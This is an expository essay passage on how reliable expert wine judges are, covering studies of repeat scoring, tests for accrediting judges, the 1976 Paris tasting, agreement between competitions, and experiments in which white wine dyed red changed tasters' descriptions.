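A much larger group of tasters took a similar test in Australia. *Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters* (Gawel and Godden, 2008) used 15 years of scores from 571 people who took an advanced tasting course at the Australian Wine Research Institute. Three-quarters were winemakers, and the rest were wine traders, researchers and a few journalists. They scored each wine overall on a 20-point scale and could weigh the different aspects of quality however they liked. They knew the course was assessing them, but not which wines in the large flights were duplicates.

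The correlation between a taster's first and second scores averaged .45 for red wines and .35 for whites. It was too high to attribute to chance for about two-thirds of the tasters with reds and about half with whites. Gawel and Godden found no systematic change in performance over the 15 years.

They also measured the gap in points between the two scores, and by this measure most tasters were consistent. The two results are compatible because a taster who gives nearly every wine between 15 and 17 points can't score the same wine very differently twice, but may still put the wines in a different order the second time. Gawel and Godden checked whether tasters were consistent merely because they bunched their scores together, and found that this was not the case for most.

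Ashton brought such studies together in *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges* (2012). The average correlation between a wine judge's repeated verdicts was .50. In six other professions for which he had comparable figures, the averages ranged from .70 to .91.

A correlation of .50 is easier to picture as a choice between two wines. If a judge scores two wines picked at random, then tastes and scores both again, how often will he prefer the same one? Tossing a coin each time would give the same choice half the time. The table gives approximate answers for the correlations above, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

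| Judges | Correlation between first and second verdicts | Same preference both times |
|---|---|---|
| Australian tasters, white wines | .35 | 61% |
| Australian tasters, red wines | .45 | 65% |
| Wine judges, Ashton's average | .50 | 67% |
| Least reliable of the six other professions | .70 | 75% |
| Most reliable of the six other professions | .91 | 86% |

An average wine judge therefore reverses about one preference in three. Many of these reversals will involve wines he rated almost equally, so it matters little which he picks.

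### The judges' defence

Hume wanted critics to judge in calm conditions, but judges at the State Fair tasted about 150 wines a day, in five flights of 30. Alcohol and tannin dull the palate even when tasters spit, and a wine can seem thin after a heavy one and rich after a light one. The three pours of a wine were served between different wines in the flight, so a judge might reasonably have experienced it differently each time.

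These conditions are a good reason not to conclude that the same people would be as erratic over one bottle at dinner. They are a weaker defense of the medals, because the fair awarded them under these conditions. A consumer who buys a wine with a gold sticker is relying on the opinion of a judge who tasted it as one of 150 wines.

Another defence is that the wines were too much alike. Wineries pay to enter competitions and don't usually send wines they expect to lose, so the judges have to separate wines within a narrow range of quality. The narrower the range, the lower the correlation between a judge's repeated scores, if his errors stay the same size. Suppose his errors have a standard deviation of 3.6 points, and the average scores he would give the wines over many tastings also have a standard deviation of 3.6. The correlation between his first and second scores will then be .50. If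 the wines differed twice as much, it would be .80. Similarly, a doctor can be consistent more easily when some patients are healthy and others gravely ill than when all are borderline cases. Part of the gap between wine judges and Ashton's other professions may therefore come from the cases they had to judge.

Similarity between the wines doesn't explain Hodgson's 3.6 points, however, because that figure comes from comparing a judge's scores for the same wine. A judge who gives one wine 80 and then 96 is inconsistent even if the other wines in the flight were much alike.

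Even these judges did better than guessing. Bodington (2017), in *The Distribution of Ratings Assigned to Blind Replicates*, examined four tastings with hidden repeats and found that judges tended to rate the repeats closer together than random scoring would. About a third of the judges came within one rank of perfect consistency, and about two-thirds within two ranks. He notes that the result depends on the judges' abilities, among other things. Four tastings is a small number, but hidden repeats are rare. *A maximum entropy estimate* counts only four experiments that used them, along with more than 20 other studies that found uncertainty in wine ratings by other means.

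The evidence fits a judge who perceives something real about each wine and reports it with a large error. The repeat scores are closer than chance, which is hard to explain if wine judging is merely random. But a judge with an error of 3.6 points would struggle to detect the difference between a score of 89 and one of 91.

### Qualifying a judge without right answers

If judges vary, a competition might want to test them before letting them award medals. Researchers have proposed several tests that don't need a list of correct scores.

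Hodgson (2009), in *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?*, proposed a weighted kappa of 0.7 as the pass mark for an expert judge. Weighted kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, so a judge loses less for changing a silver to a bronze than for changing a gold to a rejection. At 0.7, a judge's weighted disagreement with himself is 30 per cent of what chance would produce. Fewer than 30 per cent of the judges in either Hodgson's study or Gawel and Godden's would have passed. The mathematics does not determine where to set the threshold, and a lower one would have passed more judges.

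Hodgson and Cao's test in *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* (2013) assumes that an expert will give similar awards to the same wine each time. The examiner sets how strict the test is by deciding how many neighbouring awards count as "similar". Hodgson and Cao calculated how likely a judge is to pass by luck at each level of strictness.

A simplified example shows why that calculation is necessary. Suppose a judge picks one of four verdicts (no award, bronze, silver or gold) at random for each glass. He will give all three pours of a wine the same verdict one time in 16. If the examiner also accepts verdicts from two neighbouring levels, such as two silvers and a bronze, the judge will pass about 34 per cent of the time, which makes one wine far too easy a test. If he has to pass on four wines in a row, his chance falls to about 1.4 per cent, so the examiner can allow small slips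 without letting many guessers through.

When Hodgson and Cao applied their test to a major competition, few judges passed, and many of those who failed had vast experience in the wine industry. This counts against picking judges by their years in the trade. It is weaker evidence against Hume's claim that practice improves taste, because the test compared professionals with a pass mark and not with beginners, who might have done even worse. Still, Larrick and Feiler's conditions for learning from experience suggest that practice would do little to improve this particular skill. A working judge almost never learns that he has just scored the same wine twice, so he gets almost no feedback on his consistency.

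A judge who gives every wine a silver medal will get a perfect score on a test that measures only consistency across repeats. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, solved this problem by using the ratio of discrimination to inconsistency, on which Ann, the invented judge of short stories, scored 12.5.

The judge in the table of wines does less well. His average scores for the four wines have a variance of 27.4. Each average comes from three glasses, so this is multiplied by three to give 82.2, which measures his discrimination. Dividing that by his inconsistency, the average variance of 22 calculated earlier, gives a ratio of 3.7. A judge who scored at random would usually get a ratio near 1, but would reach 3.7 or more about 6 per cent of the time. By the usual standard of 5 per cent, this judge has narrowly failed to show that he can tell the four wines apart,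 even though his averages run from 80 to 91. The judge who gives everything a silver shows no discrimination, so his consistency doesn't count in his favour on this measure.

Weiss and other colleagues later tested the ratio on tasks that had right answers. In one experiment, 12 experienced golfers putted towards a target from several distances. The researchers calculated each golfer's ratio from how far the ball travelled, ignoring where the target was. The resulting ranking correlated .68 with the ranking by accuracy. For 20 students doing mental arithmetic, the equivalent correlation was .46. The ratio can therefore detect skill without an answer key. But the golfers all had the same target, and nobody can be sure that a group of wine judges shares one.

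A single number also doesn't show why a judge does badly. Cao and Stokes (2010), in *Evaluation of Wine Judge Performance through Three Characteristics*, separated bias, discrimination and variation in the scores from an American competition. Bias here means a judge's habit of scoring higher or lower than the other judges. Suppose most judges give three wines about 82, 88 and 94. A judge who gives them 79, 85 and 91 is biased, and an organiser can correct this by adding three points to all his scores. One who gives them 87, 88 and 89 discriminates poorly, because he puts them in the right order but hardly separates them. One who gives them 88, 84 and 95 today and 80, 91 and 92 tomorrow has too much variation, and no adjustment to his scores will fix that. Cao and Stokes suggest using these measures to select and train judges.

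Hidden repeats take up glasses and tasting time, so Bodington (2020), in *Rate the Raters*, looked for a test suited to ordinary competition conditions. He used the scores that 54 judges had given to 2,811 wines and measured how strongly the judges' ratings correlated. Most of the correlations were strong and positive, but about 10 per cent of the judges were indistinguishable from people scoring at random. This method needs no repeated pours and catches judges who are guessing, but it would also fail a careful judge whose steady preferences differed from everyone else's, because it measures consensus rather than reliability.

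### A consistent judge with the wrong rule

A judge who scored red wines only by colour, as the invented Ben scored stories only by length, would do well on every test that uses repeats. Three pours from one bottle look the same, so her pooled standard deviation would be zero and her weighted kappa would be 1. She would pass Hodgson and Cao's test however strict it was, and her ratio would be infinite, like Ben's. At the State Fair, she would have been in the top tenth of judges.

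Gawel and Godden's results suggest that something like this may happen in a milder form. Their tasters were more reliable with red wines than with whites, and Gawel and Godden thought the tasters might be using the colour of the reds as a cue to quality. That could be reasonable, since deeper colour in red wine often goes with stronger flavour and other qualities that people value. But if this explanation is right, some of the extra reliability came from seeing the wine, and it would have appeared even if colour was a poor guide to the quality of those wines.

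Selecting a competition's judges by consistency alone may make the judging worse, because a judge who attends to balance, texture and how a flavour develops will change her mind more often than one who follows a simple rule. The same could happen if an AI developer slips repeated pairs into the writing comparisons it gives raters and keeps only the raters who never contradict themselves.

Cao and Stokes's method and Bodington's both compare a judge with her colleagues, so either might catch the judge who scores by colour, unless her colleagues also score by colour.

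## How far judges agree with one another: Paris in 1976 and thirteen American competitions

The inconsistency Hodgson found at the State Fair limits how far judges can agree, because a judge who can't repeat his own score will struggle to match anyone else's. The best-known evidence on agreement comes from a tasting in Paris on 24 May 1976. Steven Spurrier, an English wine merchant in the city, and his colleague Patricia Gallagher invited nine French judges to compare French and Californian wines without seeing the labels. The judges included a magazine editor, several restaurateurs and the co-owner of a famous Burgundy estate.

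The nine judges tasted ten white wines (six from California and four from Burgundy) and ten reds (six from California and four from Bordeaux), and scored each out of 20. The organisers added up the judges' scores for each wine and left out their own. Californian wines came first in both groups, Chateau Montelena among the whites and Stag's Leap Wine Cellars among the reds. The result, soon known as the Judgment of Paris, greatly improved California's reputation for wine.

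The judges did not agree closely. The intraclass correlation between their scores, which is 1 when judges give identical scores, was .22 for the reds and .36 for the whites. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it usually falls if one judge marks lower than the others or uses a wider range of marks.

*Wine Stars & Bars* (Bodington, 2025) gives the ordinary correlation for each pair of judges on the white wines. The average for the nine official judges is .54, which looks much better, but one unpopular wine probably accounts for part of the difference. The David Bruce Chardonnay scored 42 points out of a possible 180, less than half the next-lowest total. The scores of judges who all mark one wine far below the rest will correlate well even if the judges disagree about the other nine. Ranking the wines removes most of this effect, because last place is then only one step below ninth. Bodington's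 measure of agreement on the rankings, Kendall's W, was .43, which is equivalent to an average correlation of about .36 between two judges' rankings.

Bodington proposes a "vinegar axiom", that even low-skill judges can recognise a very flawed wine and will agree with better judges about it. Hume similarly expected judges to agree when comparing works far apart in merit.

Some of the agreement may also have come from conversation. The scores of the judges Raymond Oliver and Jean-Claude Vrinat had a correlation of 1.00 to two decimal places, which would be very unlikely if they had worked separately. Bodington cites a report by George Taber, the journalist who covered the tasting, that the judges discussed the wines while scoring them. Like Goldman's disciples, a judge who adopts his neighbour's opinion adds little independent evidence.

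### Whether anybody won

In Bodington's table, Chateau Montelena and a Burgundy, Meursault Charmes, both have 130.5 points, though other sources give the Burgundy 126.5. The judges disagreed more about Montelena than about any other white. Its scores had a standard deviation of 5 points, compared with 1.3 for the Meursault. If nine other judges of the same kind had tasted Montelena, its total would typically have differed by about 15 points, so the four-point lead in the other sources means very little.

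Bodington reanalysed the tasting with the Plackett-Luce model, which uses each judge's ranking of the wines. The model gives every wine a probability of being a judge's first choice. The probability of a whole ranking is the chance that the top wine would beat all the others, multiplied by the chance that the second would beat those still left, and so on down the list. A computer finds the first-choice probabilities that make the judges' actual rankings most likely.

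The Meursault came out ahead, with a .27 probability of being a judge's favourite, compared with .24 for the Montelena. For a choice between only two wines, the model becomes the Bradley-Terry formula used in reward models, so a judge would prefer the Meursault to the Montelena with a probability of .27/(.27 + .24), or 53 per cent, which is only slightly better than even. The rankings as a whole were still much too similar to be random, and the model gave the David Bruce almost no chance of being anyone's favourite. The judges could distinguish good whites from bad ones, but their rankings did not establish which was best.

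Stag's Leap has no firmer claim to have won the reds. It finished only a point or two ahead of Château Mouton-Rothschild, and the judges agreed even less about the reds than about the whites.

### How much two judges usually agree

The Paris judges did not disagree unusually much. Ashton's review found an average correlation of .34 between different wine judges, compared with .50 between a judge's repeated scores for the same wines. At the 2019 California State Fair, Bodington found that most correlations between pairs of judges lay between .3 and .7. The forms at the fair listed each wine's grape, vintage, alcohol and sugar, and shared expectations about these details could have brought the judges' scores closer together.

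Judges at a bottled-water competition, who supplied 1,645 ratings, agreed with one another about as much as the judges in Paris did. This doesn't show that the two groups were equally skilled, because agreement also depends on how much the items differ.

Ashton's two averages also give a rough idea of why wine judges disagree. If a judge's repeated scores correlate .50, about half the variance in his scores is noise. He shares another .34 with other judges, which leaves .16 for steady preferences that they don't share. The averages come from different studies, so these shares are only approximate, but they suggest that noise causes about three times as much disagreement as lasting differences in taste. Hume's blameless differences of temperament would be part of the .16.

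### What averaging does

Averaging several judges' scores reduces both the noise and the influence of any one person's preferences. Suppose .34 of the variance in each judge's scores is common to all the judges, and the other .66 is specific to that judge. When a panel of four averages its scores, the common part stays at .34, but the individual parts partly cancel, so their variance falls to a quarter of .66, or .165. The common part is now .34 out of a total of .505, or .67, which is the correlation to expect between the panel's average scores and those of four other judges from the same pool.

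The Spearman-Brown formula gives this result for a panel of any size. If *r* is the correlation between two judges and *k* is the number of judges on each panel, the expected correlation between two panels' averages is:

*k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With *r* at .34, a panel of ten has a reliability of about .84, and reaching .95 would take 37 judges. Using the Paris intraclass correlations for *r* gives a panel of nine a reliability of about .84 for the whites and .72 for the reds. Another nine French judges would therefore probably have produced a similar overall order but could easily have chosen a different winner.

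Lawless and colleagues found a large gain from averaging in a panel of six judges who scored the same wines twice. The individual judges' first and second scores correlated .53, while the panel's mean scores correlated .90. Because the same six people, with the same personal preferences, scored the wines both times, the .90 measures the panel's reliability rather than its agreement with other experts. If two judges' scores correlate .34, the formula predicts a correlation of only .76 between the mean scores of two different panels of six.

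### Gold in one competition and nothing in another

Hodgson (2009), in *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions*, found that a wine's success at one competition was a very poor guide to its success at another. The formula suggests it should be a fair guide, since competitions generally use panels. Hodgson compared the results of 4,167 wines and found an average correlation of .11 between two competitions. The newsletter California Grapevine had collected the entries and awards he used, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow*.

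Of the 2,440 wines entered in more than three competitions, 1,142 won at least one gold medal. But 957 of those (84 per cent) won nothing in at least one other competition.

The second figure is less damning than it sounds, because these wines had several chances to fail. Suppose a wine that has won gold at one competition is entered in four more, each of which gives no award to 40 per cent of its entries. If those four results were pure luck, the wine would have an 87 per cent chance of getting no award in at least one of them. A wine somewhat better than average would still be likely to miss out at least once.

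Hodgson's comparison with chance accounts for the number of competitions each wine entered. *Fun With Statistics* describes how he took wines that had entered the same number of competitions, say five, and counted how many had won no golds, one gold, two golds and so on. He compared these counts with the results of five tosses of a coin weighted to come up heads 9 per cent of the time, because a wine had about a 9 per cent chance of gold at any one competition. The graphs of the two sets of results were nearly identical.

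The middle column below shows the results that chance would produce for 1,000 wines that each enter five competitions. The last column shows the results if every competition gave its golds to the same wines.

| Gold medals won | Chance alone | Perfect agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 624 | 910 |
| One | 309 | 0 |
| Two | 61 | 0 |
| Three or more | 6 | 90 |

Hodgson concluded that winning gold at one competition is statistically independent of winning it at another. His results rule out near-perfect agreement between competitions, but they are weaker evidence that the competitions didn't agree at all, because a little agreement would barely change the graph. If the scores behind the medals follow a bell curve and correlate at .11, a gold at one competition raises the chance of gold at the next from 9 per cent to between 12 and 13 per cent, which is of very little use to somebody choosing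 a bottle.

The formula predicts a correlation of .67 for panels of four, but the competitions correlated only .11, which is harder to explain. Hodgson told the Los Angeles Times that either the judges were unreliable or the wineries were sending different samples to different events. Medals are also cruder than scores, and within each competition different panels judge different wines, so a wine may get a generous panel at one event and a harsh one at the next.

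Another likely reason is that the formula treats everything a panel's members have in common as if the next panel would share it. If the judges on one panel all taste a sharp, dry wine straight after several sweet ones, they may all find it refreshing and mark it up. Their scores will correlate well, but only because of the tasting order, which will be different at the next competition. Hodgson's data can't show how much each explanation contributed, but they show that a panel's members can agree with one another far better than the panel agrees with those at other competitions.

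### What averaging cannot repair

Adding judges to a panel doesn't remove a bias they share. If every judge in Paris tasted the wines in the same order, any advantage a wine gained from its place in that order raised all nine of its scores. Bodington confirmed with Spurrier and Taber that the order of pouring had never been disclosed, so nobody can now check for this effect.

An average of judges' scores may be very stable, but it is hard to say what it measures when the judges are not all scoring the same thing. Bodington reports that when judges compared notes after a tasting, one had looked for wines typical of their kind, another for quality, and a third for whatever he liked. Several said they gave high ratings because medals kept the competition in business.

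A total can also hide disagreement among judges. If three judges score wines from 1 to 5, one wine may get 3, 3 and 3 and another 5, 3 and 1. Both total 9, though the judges agree only on the first. With nine judges and whole-number scores from 0 to 20, Bodington calculates that a wine can receive 794 billion different sets of scores. Most of the totals in Paris could each have come from more than six billion of these sets.

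These enormous numbers describe what the judges could have done and would be the same if the judges had agreed perfectly, so they are less alarming than they look. Competitions should publish the spread of the scores as well as the total. A buyer who wants a safe choice might reasonably prefer the Meursault, which all nine judges scored much alike, to the Montelena. But he can't tell from the spread alone whether the judges' disagreement was noise or a real difference in taste.

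Simple totals also give more power to judges who use more of the scale. Suppose two judges give wine X 86 and 87 points and wine Y 84 and 85, while a third gives X 76 and Y 92. Y wins by 12 points, although two of the three judges preferred X. De Nicolò and Dubois (2026), in *Quality Certification under Uncertainty*, would correct this by standardising each judge's scores. They subtract the judge's average from every score and divide the result by the judge's standard deviation, so that all judges' scores have the same average and spread. X then wins by two judges to one.

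Standardising discards useful information if the third judge marked X down because he had noticed a fault the others missed. De Nicolò and Dubois also rescale the scores so that every jury has the same average across the wines it judged. This is fair if the juries received equally good wines, but if one jury happened to get the best entries, rescaling would lower many of their scores.

They tested the method on 123 white and 266 red wines from the 2022 Citadelles du Vin competition, and they count the narrower spread of the standardised scores as a reduction in risk. But averages of standardised scores bunch together whenever judges disagree, so a narrower spread does not show that the scores are more accurate.

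De Nicolò and Dubois also object to competitions giving a medal to a wine with 90 points and none to a wine with 89 when the difference is within the margin of error. They calculate the smallest statistically significant gap and use it as the unit for sorting wines into classes. This sensibly makes the classes wider, but the problem remains because their formula drops fractions of a unit, so a wine at 1.99 units and one at 2.01 still fall into different classes.

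Even with perfect scores, medals from different competitions would mean different things. De Nicolò and Dubois compare five of the largest:

| Competition | Entries that win a medal | Award for 90 points |
|---|---|---|
| International Wine & Spirit Competition | 83% | Gold |
| Decanter World Wine Awards | 82% | Silver |
| International Wine Challenge | 71% | Silver |
| Mundus Vini | 30% | Gold |
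| Concours Mondial de Bruxelles | 30% | Gold |

At the first of these, winning a medal shows only that a wine ranked above roughly the bottom sixth of the entries. De Nicolò and Dubois recommend that competitions disclose the share of wines eligible for medals, which would cost little and help buyers immediately.

VoxEU's *Ranking wines using the Shapley value* suggests that the problem with tastings like those Hodgson studied may come from the rating method rather than the judges. The examples above show that the method matters, but changing how scores are added up cannot make a judge consistent when scoring the same wine twice.

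### Whether critics can predict other people's tastes

Agreement among experts would be of limited use to other drinkers if experts liked different wines from everyone else. Analytis, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *A recommender-network perspective on the informational value of critics and crowds*, tested whether they do, using 25,907 ratings of Bordeaux wines from 14 professional critics or publications and 120 amateurs on Vivino, a wine-rating app. The average correlation was .60 between two critics, .27 between two amateurs, and .36 between a critic and an amateur. On average, then, an amateur's ratings correlated more strongly with a critic's than with another amateur's.

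One explanation is that critics and amateurs have much the same tastes but amateurs report theirs with more noise. If that were the full explanation, the correlation between a critic and an amateur should be √(.60 × .27), or .40. The actual correlation is .36, a little lower. There is little evidence here that critics have a professional taste that ordinary wine enthusiasts don't share.

Analytis and colleagues then tried to predict what each person would like. They repeatedly hid ten of a person's ratings and used the rest to find the advisers whose ratings were most similar to that person's. They used those advisers' scores to predict which of two hidden wines the person had rated higher. For the average amateur, predictions from critics were right over 3 percentage points more often than predictions from other amateurs. Even the single most similar critic did better than a group of similar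 amateurs. Combining critics and amateurs helped slightly more once there were at least five advisers, and some amateurs got the best predictions from other amateurs alone.

This supports Levinson's idea of the good critic as a guide, but the advantage was small and may be partly because critics had rated more of the wines. The average critic had rated 53 per cent of them and the average amateur less than 5 per cent, which made it easier to match a reader with a suitable critic than with a suitable amateur. The amateurs had each rated more than 50 of these wines, so they were keener on Bordeaux than most people.

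The critics also knew the makers and past reputations of the young Bordeaux they were rating, and this may help explain why they agreed with one another much more than judges in blind tastings do. Vivino's users can generally see the label as well. If critics and amateurs both give extra points to a famous château, a critic's score will predict an amateur's rating even if neither can taste what makes the château famous.

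The result may not carry over to other arts either. Analytis and colleagues compare their findings with an earlier study of films, in which recommendations based on thousands of amateurs were slightly better than those based on selected critics. They suggest that access may explain the difference, since almost anyone can watch many films but few people can afford hundreds of bottles of Bordeaux.

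## White wine dyed red

Judges in a blind tasting can't see the label, but they can usually see the wine's color. In the best-known experiment on how color affects tasters, Morrot, Brochet and Dubourdieu (*The Color of Odors*, 2001) gave 54 tasters in Bordeaux a white wine and the same wine dyed red. The tasters mostly described the dyed wine in words they had used a week earlier for a real red.

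The tasters in the experiment were students, and nobody asked them which wine was red. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that wine experts can't tell red wine from white, though newspapers often cite it as proof. Later experiments give better evidence that colour changes what people say they smell, and the effect appeared in professionals too.

### Cherries for reds, lemons for whites

Morrot and colleagues first studied how professionals write about wine, using 15,000 tasting notes: 7,000 by the American critic Robert Parker, 3,000 by the French journalist Jacques Dupont, 3,000 from the French guidebook *Guide Hachette*, and 2,000 from a French winemaker's personal records.

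A program called ALCESTE analysed each collection separately. It reduced words to their roots, cut the text into pieces about a sentence long, and grouped pieces that used the same words, without using their meanings. The researchers had labelled each note with the wine's colour, but the program didn't use these labels for grouping. In all four collections, the program first separated notes on red wines from notes on white wines.

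Dupont's words for smells divided sharply between white and red wines, and most of the things he named were roughly the colour of the wine. He mentioned lemon 103 times, always in the white-wine group, and cherry 309 times, 84 per cent of them in the red-wine group. Honey, straw, butter and pear also went with the whites, while blackcurrant, prune, chocolate and tobacco went with the reds.

Red wines may smell more of cherries than white wines do, or tasters may think of red fruit because they see a red wine. Tasting notes can't separate these explanations if their writers could see the wine.

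### One white wine in two glasses

The researchers recruited 54 undergraduates studying oenology, the science of winemaking, at the University of Bordeaux. At the first session, each student received a white and a red Bordeaux in clear glasses. The students described how the wines smelled, using words from a list the researchers supplied or their own, and said which wine had each smell more strongly.

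A week later, the students came back and received two more glasses, one of the same white wine and one of that wine colored with a red dye made from grape skins. Each student also got back their own list of words, now in alphabetical order and with no sign of which wine each word had described. They again had to say which glass had each smell more strongly.

Suppose a student had described the white wine as "lemon" and "honey" and the red as "blackcurrant" and "prune". At the second session, she reaches "blackcurrant" and can't smell it in either glass. She can't answer "neither" or "both the same", so she may choose the red-looking glass because blackcurrant is a red-wine word. Another student may see the red colour and vividly smell blackcurrant. Because both give the same answer, the experiment can show the direction of colour's influence but not its strength.

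Morrot and colleagues call the result a real perceptual illusion and conclude that, in this task, the contribution of the senses was negligible. But they had given the students two glasses of the same wine. Apart from any trace left by the dye, the glasses smelled the same, so colour was bound to decide most of the answers. To compare the influence of smell with that of colour, the researchers would have needed a test in which the two suggested different answers, for example with the dyed white beside a real red.

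### How the story changed

Alexander's *Is Wine Fake?* quotes the Guardian's version of the story, in which 54 "wine experts" called the dyed wine "jammy" and failed to spot that both glasses came from the same bottle. The published paper lists the red-wine words that at least three students used, and "jammy" isn't one of them. Nobody asked the students whether the wines came from the same bottle, or which they thought was better.

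Gambero Rosso's *Visual cues can be deceptive* says the tasters compared a real red wine with the dyed white, but they never received the two together. It also wrongly calls the tasters experts, saying colour misled "even the most refined experts". That second mistake appears in academic journals too. Ward et al. (2023) cite the experiment as evidence of bias in expert wine tasters.

The corrections are also old. Science Snopes' *about that wine experiment* (2013) points out that the tasters were students and that they had to assign every word to one glass or the other. It also quotes Brochet saying that 2 or 3 per cent of people detect the white-wine flavour. That figure can't come from the published experiment, which included no question about whether a wine was really white.

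In several separate tests, Morrot and colleagues had other people smell a wine they couldn't see and say whether it was red or white. About 70 per cent of the answers were right, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing, though the success rate varied a good deal from wine to wine. So the paper that made the story famous also contains evidence that people can tell red from white by smell, though not reliably.

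### Whether the tasters could detect the dye

The experiment depends on the dye having no smell. To check this, the researchers gave 50 people from another campus three opaque glasses, two with the same version of the wine (dyed or undyed) and one with the other, and asked them to pick the odd one out. Each person did this six times, for a total of 300 trials. Guessing would give about 100 right answers, and the group got 120.

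Morrot and colleagues treat this as no significant difference, but a calculation that is not in their paper suggests otherwise. If the two wines were indistinguishable, 120 or more right answers would occur slightly less than once in 100 such tests (a one-sided binomial *p* of about .009). The calculation treats the 300 trials as independent, although each person did six.

The researchers also point out that nobody got more than four out of six. This is weak evidence that the dye was undetectable, because a group in which everyone could detect it slightly might easily contain no high scorers. If each person had a 40 per cent chance of being right on each trial, there would be about a one in eight chance that nobody in a group of 50 got five or six right.

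The difference between the dyed and undyed wine can't have been large. A group that noticed the dye on 30 trials and guessed on the other 270, with a one-in-three chance of being right, would be expected to get 120 right. A difference people notice one time in ten would be unlikely to make them mistake the wine for a red. The participants also tasted the wines, so they may have noticed something in the mouth rather than a smell. Still, the check doesn't establish that the dye was undetectable, though later researchers have assumed it was. The best way round the problem is to give people the same dyed wine twice, once in a glass that shows the colour and once in a glass that hides it, so that any smell from the dye is present both times.

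### Professionals and social drinkers in New Zealand

Parr, White and Heatherbell (2003), in *The Nose Knows*, tested 29 New Zealand wine experts with white wine dyed red. About half were winemakers or grape growers, and the rest were judges, critics, merchants and serious enthusiasts. Each expert first smelled a Chardonnay and a Pinot Noir and chose two words for each. The researchers then presented four wines: the Chardonnay, the Chardonnay dyed a deeper gold, the Chardonnay dyed red, and the Pinot Noir. Each wine appeared twice in a clear glass and twice in an opaque one, for 16 glasses in all. The experts could smell the wines but not taste them.

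For each glass, the expert rated all four words by marking a 100-millimetre line from "absent" to "extreme". This removed the problem of forced choice, because an expert who smelled no plum could say so.

Colour did affect the experts, who distinguished less clearly between their white-wine and red-wine words for the red-dyed Chardonnay when they could see it than when they couldn't (*p* = .0005). But even in the clear glass, they rated the white-wine words higher than the red-wine words for this wine.

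The gold dye had no clear effect. Parr and colleagues suggest that a deeper gold might lead an expert to expect more butter and oak but less fresh fruit, and that these two changes may have cancelled each other out.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 23 people who drank wine at least once a month but had no training. They had predicted that these social drinkers would be harder to mislead because they knew less about what each colour should smell like. The social drinkers' ratings of the red-dyed wine didn't change significantly when they could see it, but this is weak support for the prediction, because they found the task very difficult and used the words almost indiscriminately for that wine. On average, they even rated it slightly higher for red-wine words than for white-wine words.

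Parr and colleagues conclude that colour influenced the social drinkers too. That is doubtful, because hiding the colour made little difference to their ratings. Chance or a faint smell from the dye could explain the result. The experts were clearly better at matching words to wines, but the study doesn't establish that colour affected them more than it affected the social drinkers. A clear effect in one group and an unclear one in the other is not good evidence that the effects differ in size, especially when one group's ratings are so erratic.

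### Red fruit in white wine

*How to transform the odor of a white wine into a red* (Twistel, Von Castell and Oberfeld-Twistel, 2022) compared a white Scheurebe, the same wine dyed red, and a real red wine. Tasters rated red-wine smells as stronger in the dyed white than in the undyed white. They also rated all three wines in black glasses, which hid the color, and still found some red-wine smells in the white wine, though weaker than in the red.

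Twistel and colleagues therefore suggest that colour works by directing attention. A wine contains many smells, some of which occur in both reds and whites. A taster who sees a red colour looks for cherry and may find a trace he would otherwise have missed. On this explanation, the cherry smell is real, but he overestimates how much of it there is.

Instead of dyeing wine, Nguyen and Durner (2024), in *Sensory Evaluation of Wine Aroma*, had a panel of experts rate 48 red and white wines from around the world, first in black glasses and then in clear ones. In the black glasses, the experts found typical white-wine smells in the reds and typical red-wine smells in the whites. Once they could see the wines, their ratings for citrus, green fruit and stone fruit generally rose for the whites and fell for the reds. Ratings for red fruit, dark fruit and oak moved the other way.

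Because the clear glasses always came second, a little of the change may have come from smelling each wine again. But the experts evidently relied on guesses about colour even when the black glasses hid it. In those glasses, they rated three oak-aged Chardonnays higher for red and dark fruit than the unoaked whites. Nguyen and Durner think the experts noticed the oak, inferred that the wine was red, and reported the fruit they expected in a red wine.

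Both studies appeared as conference posters, so their results deserve less weight than those of a full paper. Using different wines and methods, they found an effect in the same direction as Parr and colleagues did.

### What people can tell without seeing

In another experiment, experts and novices smelled six reds, six whites and six rosés in dark glasses and sorted them by colour. Both groups could identify the reds and the whites but not the rosés. The two groups performed equally well, though the researchers had expected the experts to do better. A third group of trained assessors sorted the wines by how alike they smelled and also separated the reds from the whites.

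These results rule out the popular claim that red and white wine smell the same to someone who can't see them. They also show that telling the two apart is a poor test of expertise, since novices can do it. Experts and novices did differ on Parr and colleagues' harder task, which was to rate particular smells.

Rosé is better suited to this deception because people can tell so little from its smell. An experiment with 168 novices and experts used a white wine, a rosé, and the same white dyed to match the rosé. For each wine, the tasters chose from a list three words for the smell and three for the flavour. Experienced tasters described the dyed wine much more like the rosé than like the undyed white. Tasters used red-fruit words for both pink wines, particularly for flavour.

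The tasters liked the dyed wine less than either of the others and found it harder to describe than the real rosé, contrary to the NZ Herald's report that experienced tasters were convinced they were drinking "a delicious rosé". They seem to have noticed that something was wrong without working out what it was. The white and the dyed white were the same wine, so unless the dye had a taste, its colour alone changed how much people enjoyed it, which matters for anyone who collects preferences.

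### Why a good taster might trust colour

Outside a laboratory, red-looking wine is almost always red wine. Suppose that one red-looking glass in 10,000 contains dyed white wine. A taster smells a red-looking glass and thinks it smells white. If he judges correctly by smell 70 per cent of the time, as in Morrot and colleagues' tests, his judgment multiplies the odds that the wine is white by 70 divided by 30, or about 2.3. The chance is now roughly one in 4,300, so he should still conclude that the wine is red.

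Colour can also suggest a wine's grape, its age and how ripe the fruit was. Tasters have to learn these associations before they can be misled by them, so experience could strengthen the influence of colour even as it improves their ability to recognise smells. Parr and colleagues cite a 1963 experiment in which Pangborn, Berg and Hansen added colouring to dry white wine and asked people how sweet it was. The colouring influenced experienced tasters more than inexperienced ones. The rosé experiment suggests that experience has this effect, but the comparison between New Zealand's experts and social drinkers is inconclusive.

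This explains the evidence better than simple gullibility does. The experts described the New Zealand wines more accurately than novices did, and an expert who ignored colour would have lost useful information. But this only partly excuses them, because Parr and colleagues had told them to rate each smell irrespective of the wine's colour, and they couldn't fully do it. A warning may not be enough either. In a study of flavoured drinks that Parr and colleagues mention, Stillman (1993) told tasters that the colour might not match the flavour, and the colour still influenced them.

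Relying on colour also makes a critic's description less informative. A reader learns something new about the wine if the critic reports blackcurrant because he smelled it, but if he reports it because the wine is dark red, the reader could have guessed the same by looking at the glass. If several critics report blackcurrant for that reason, their agreement adds no information either.

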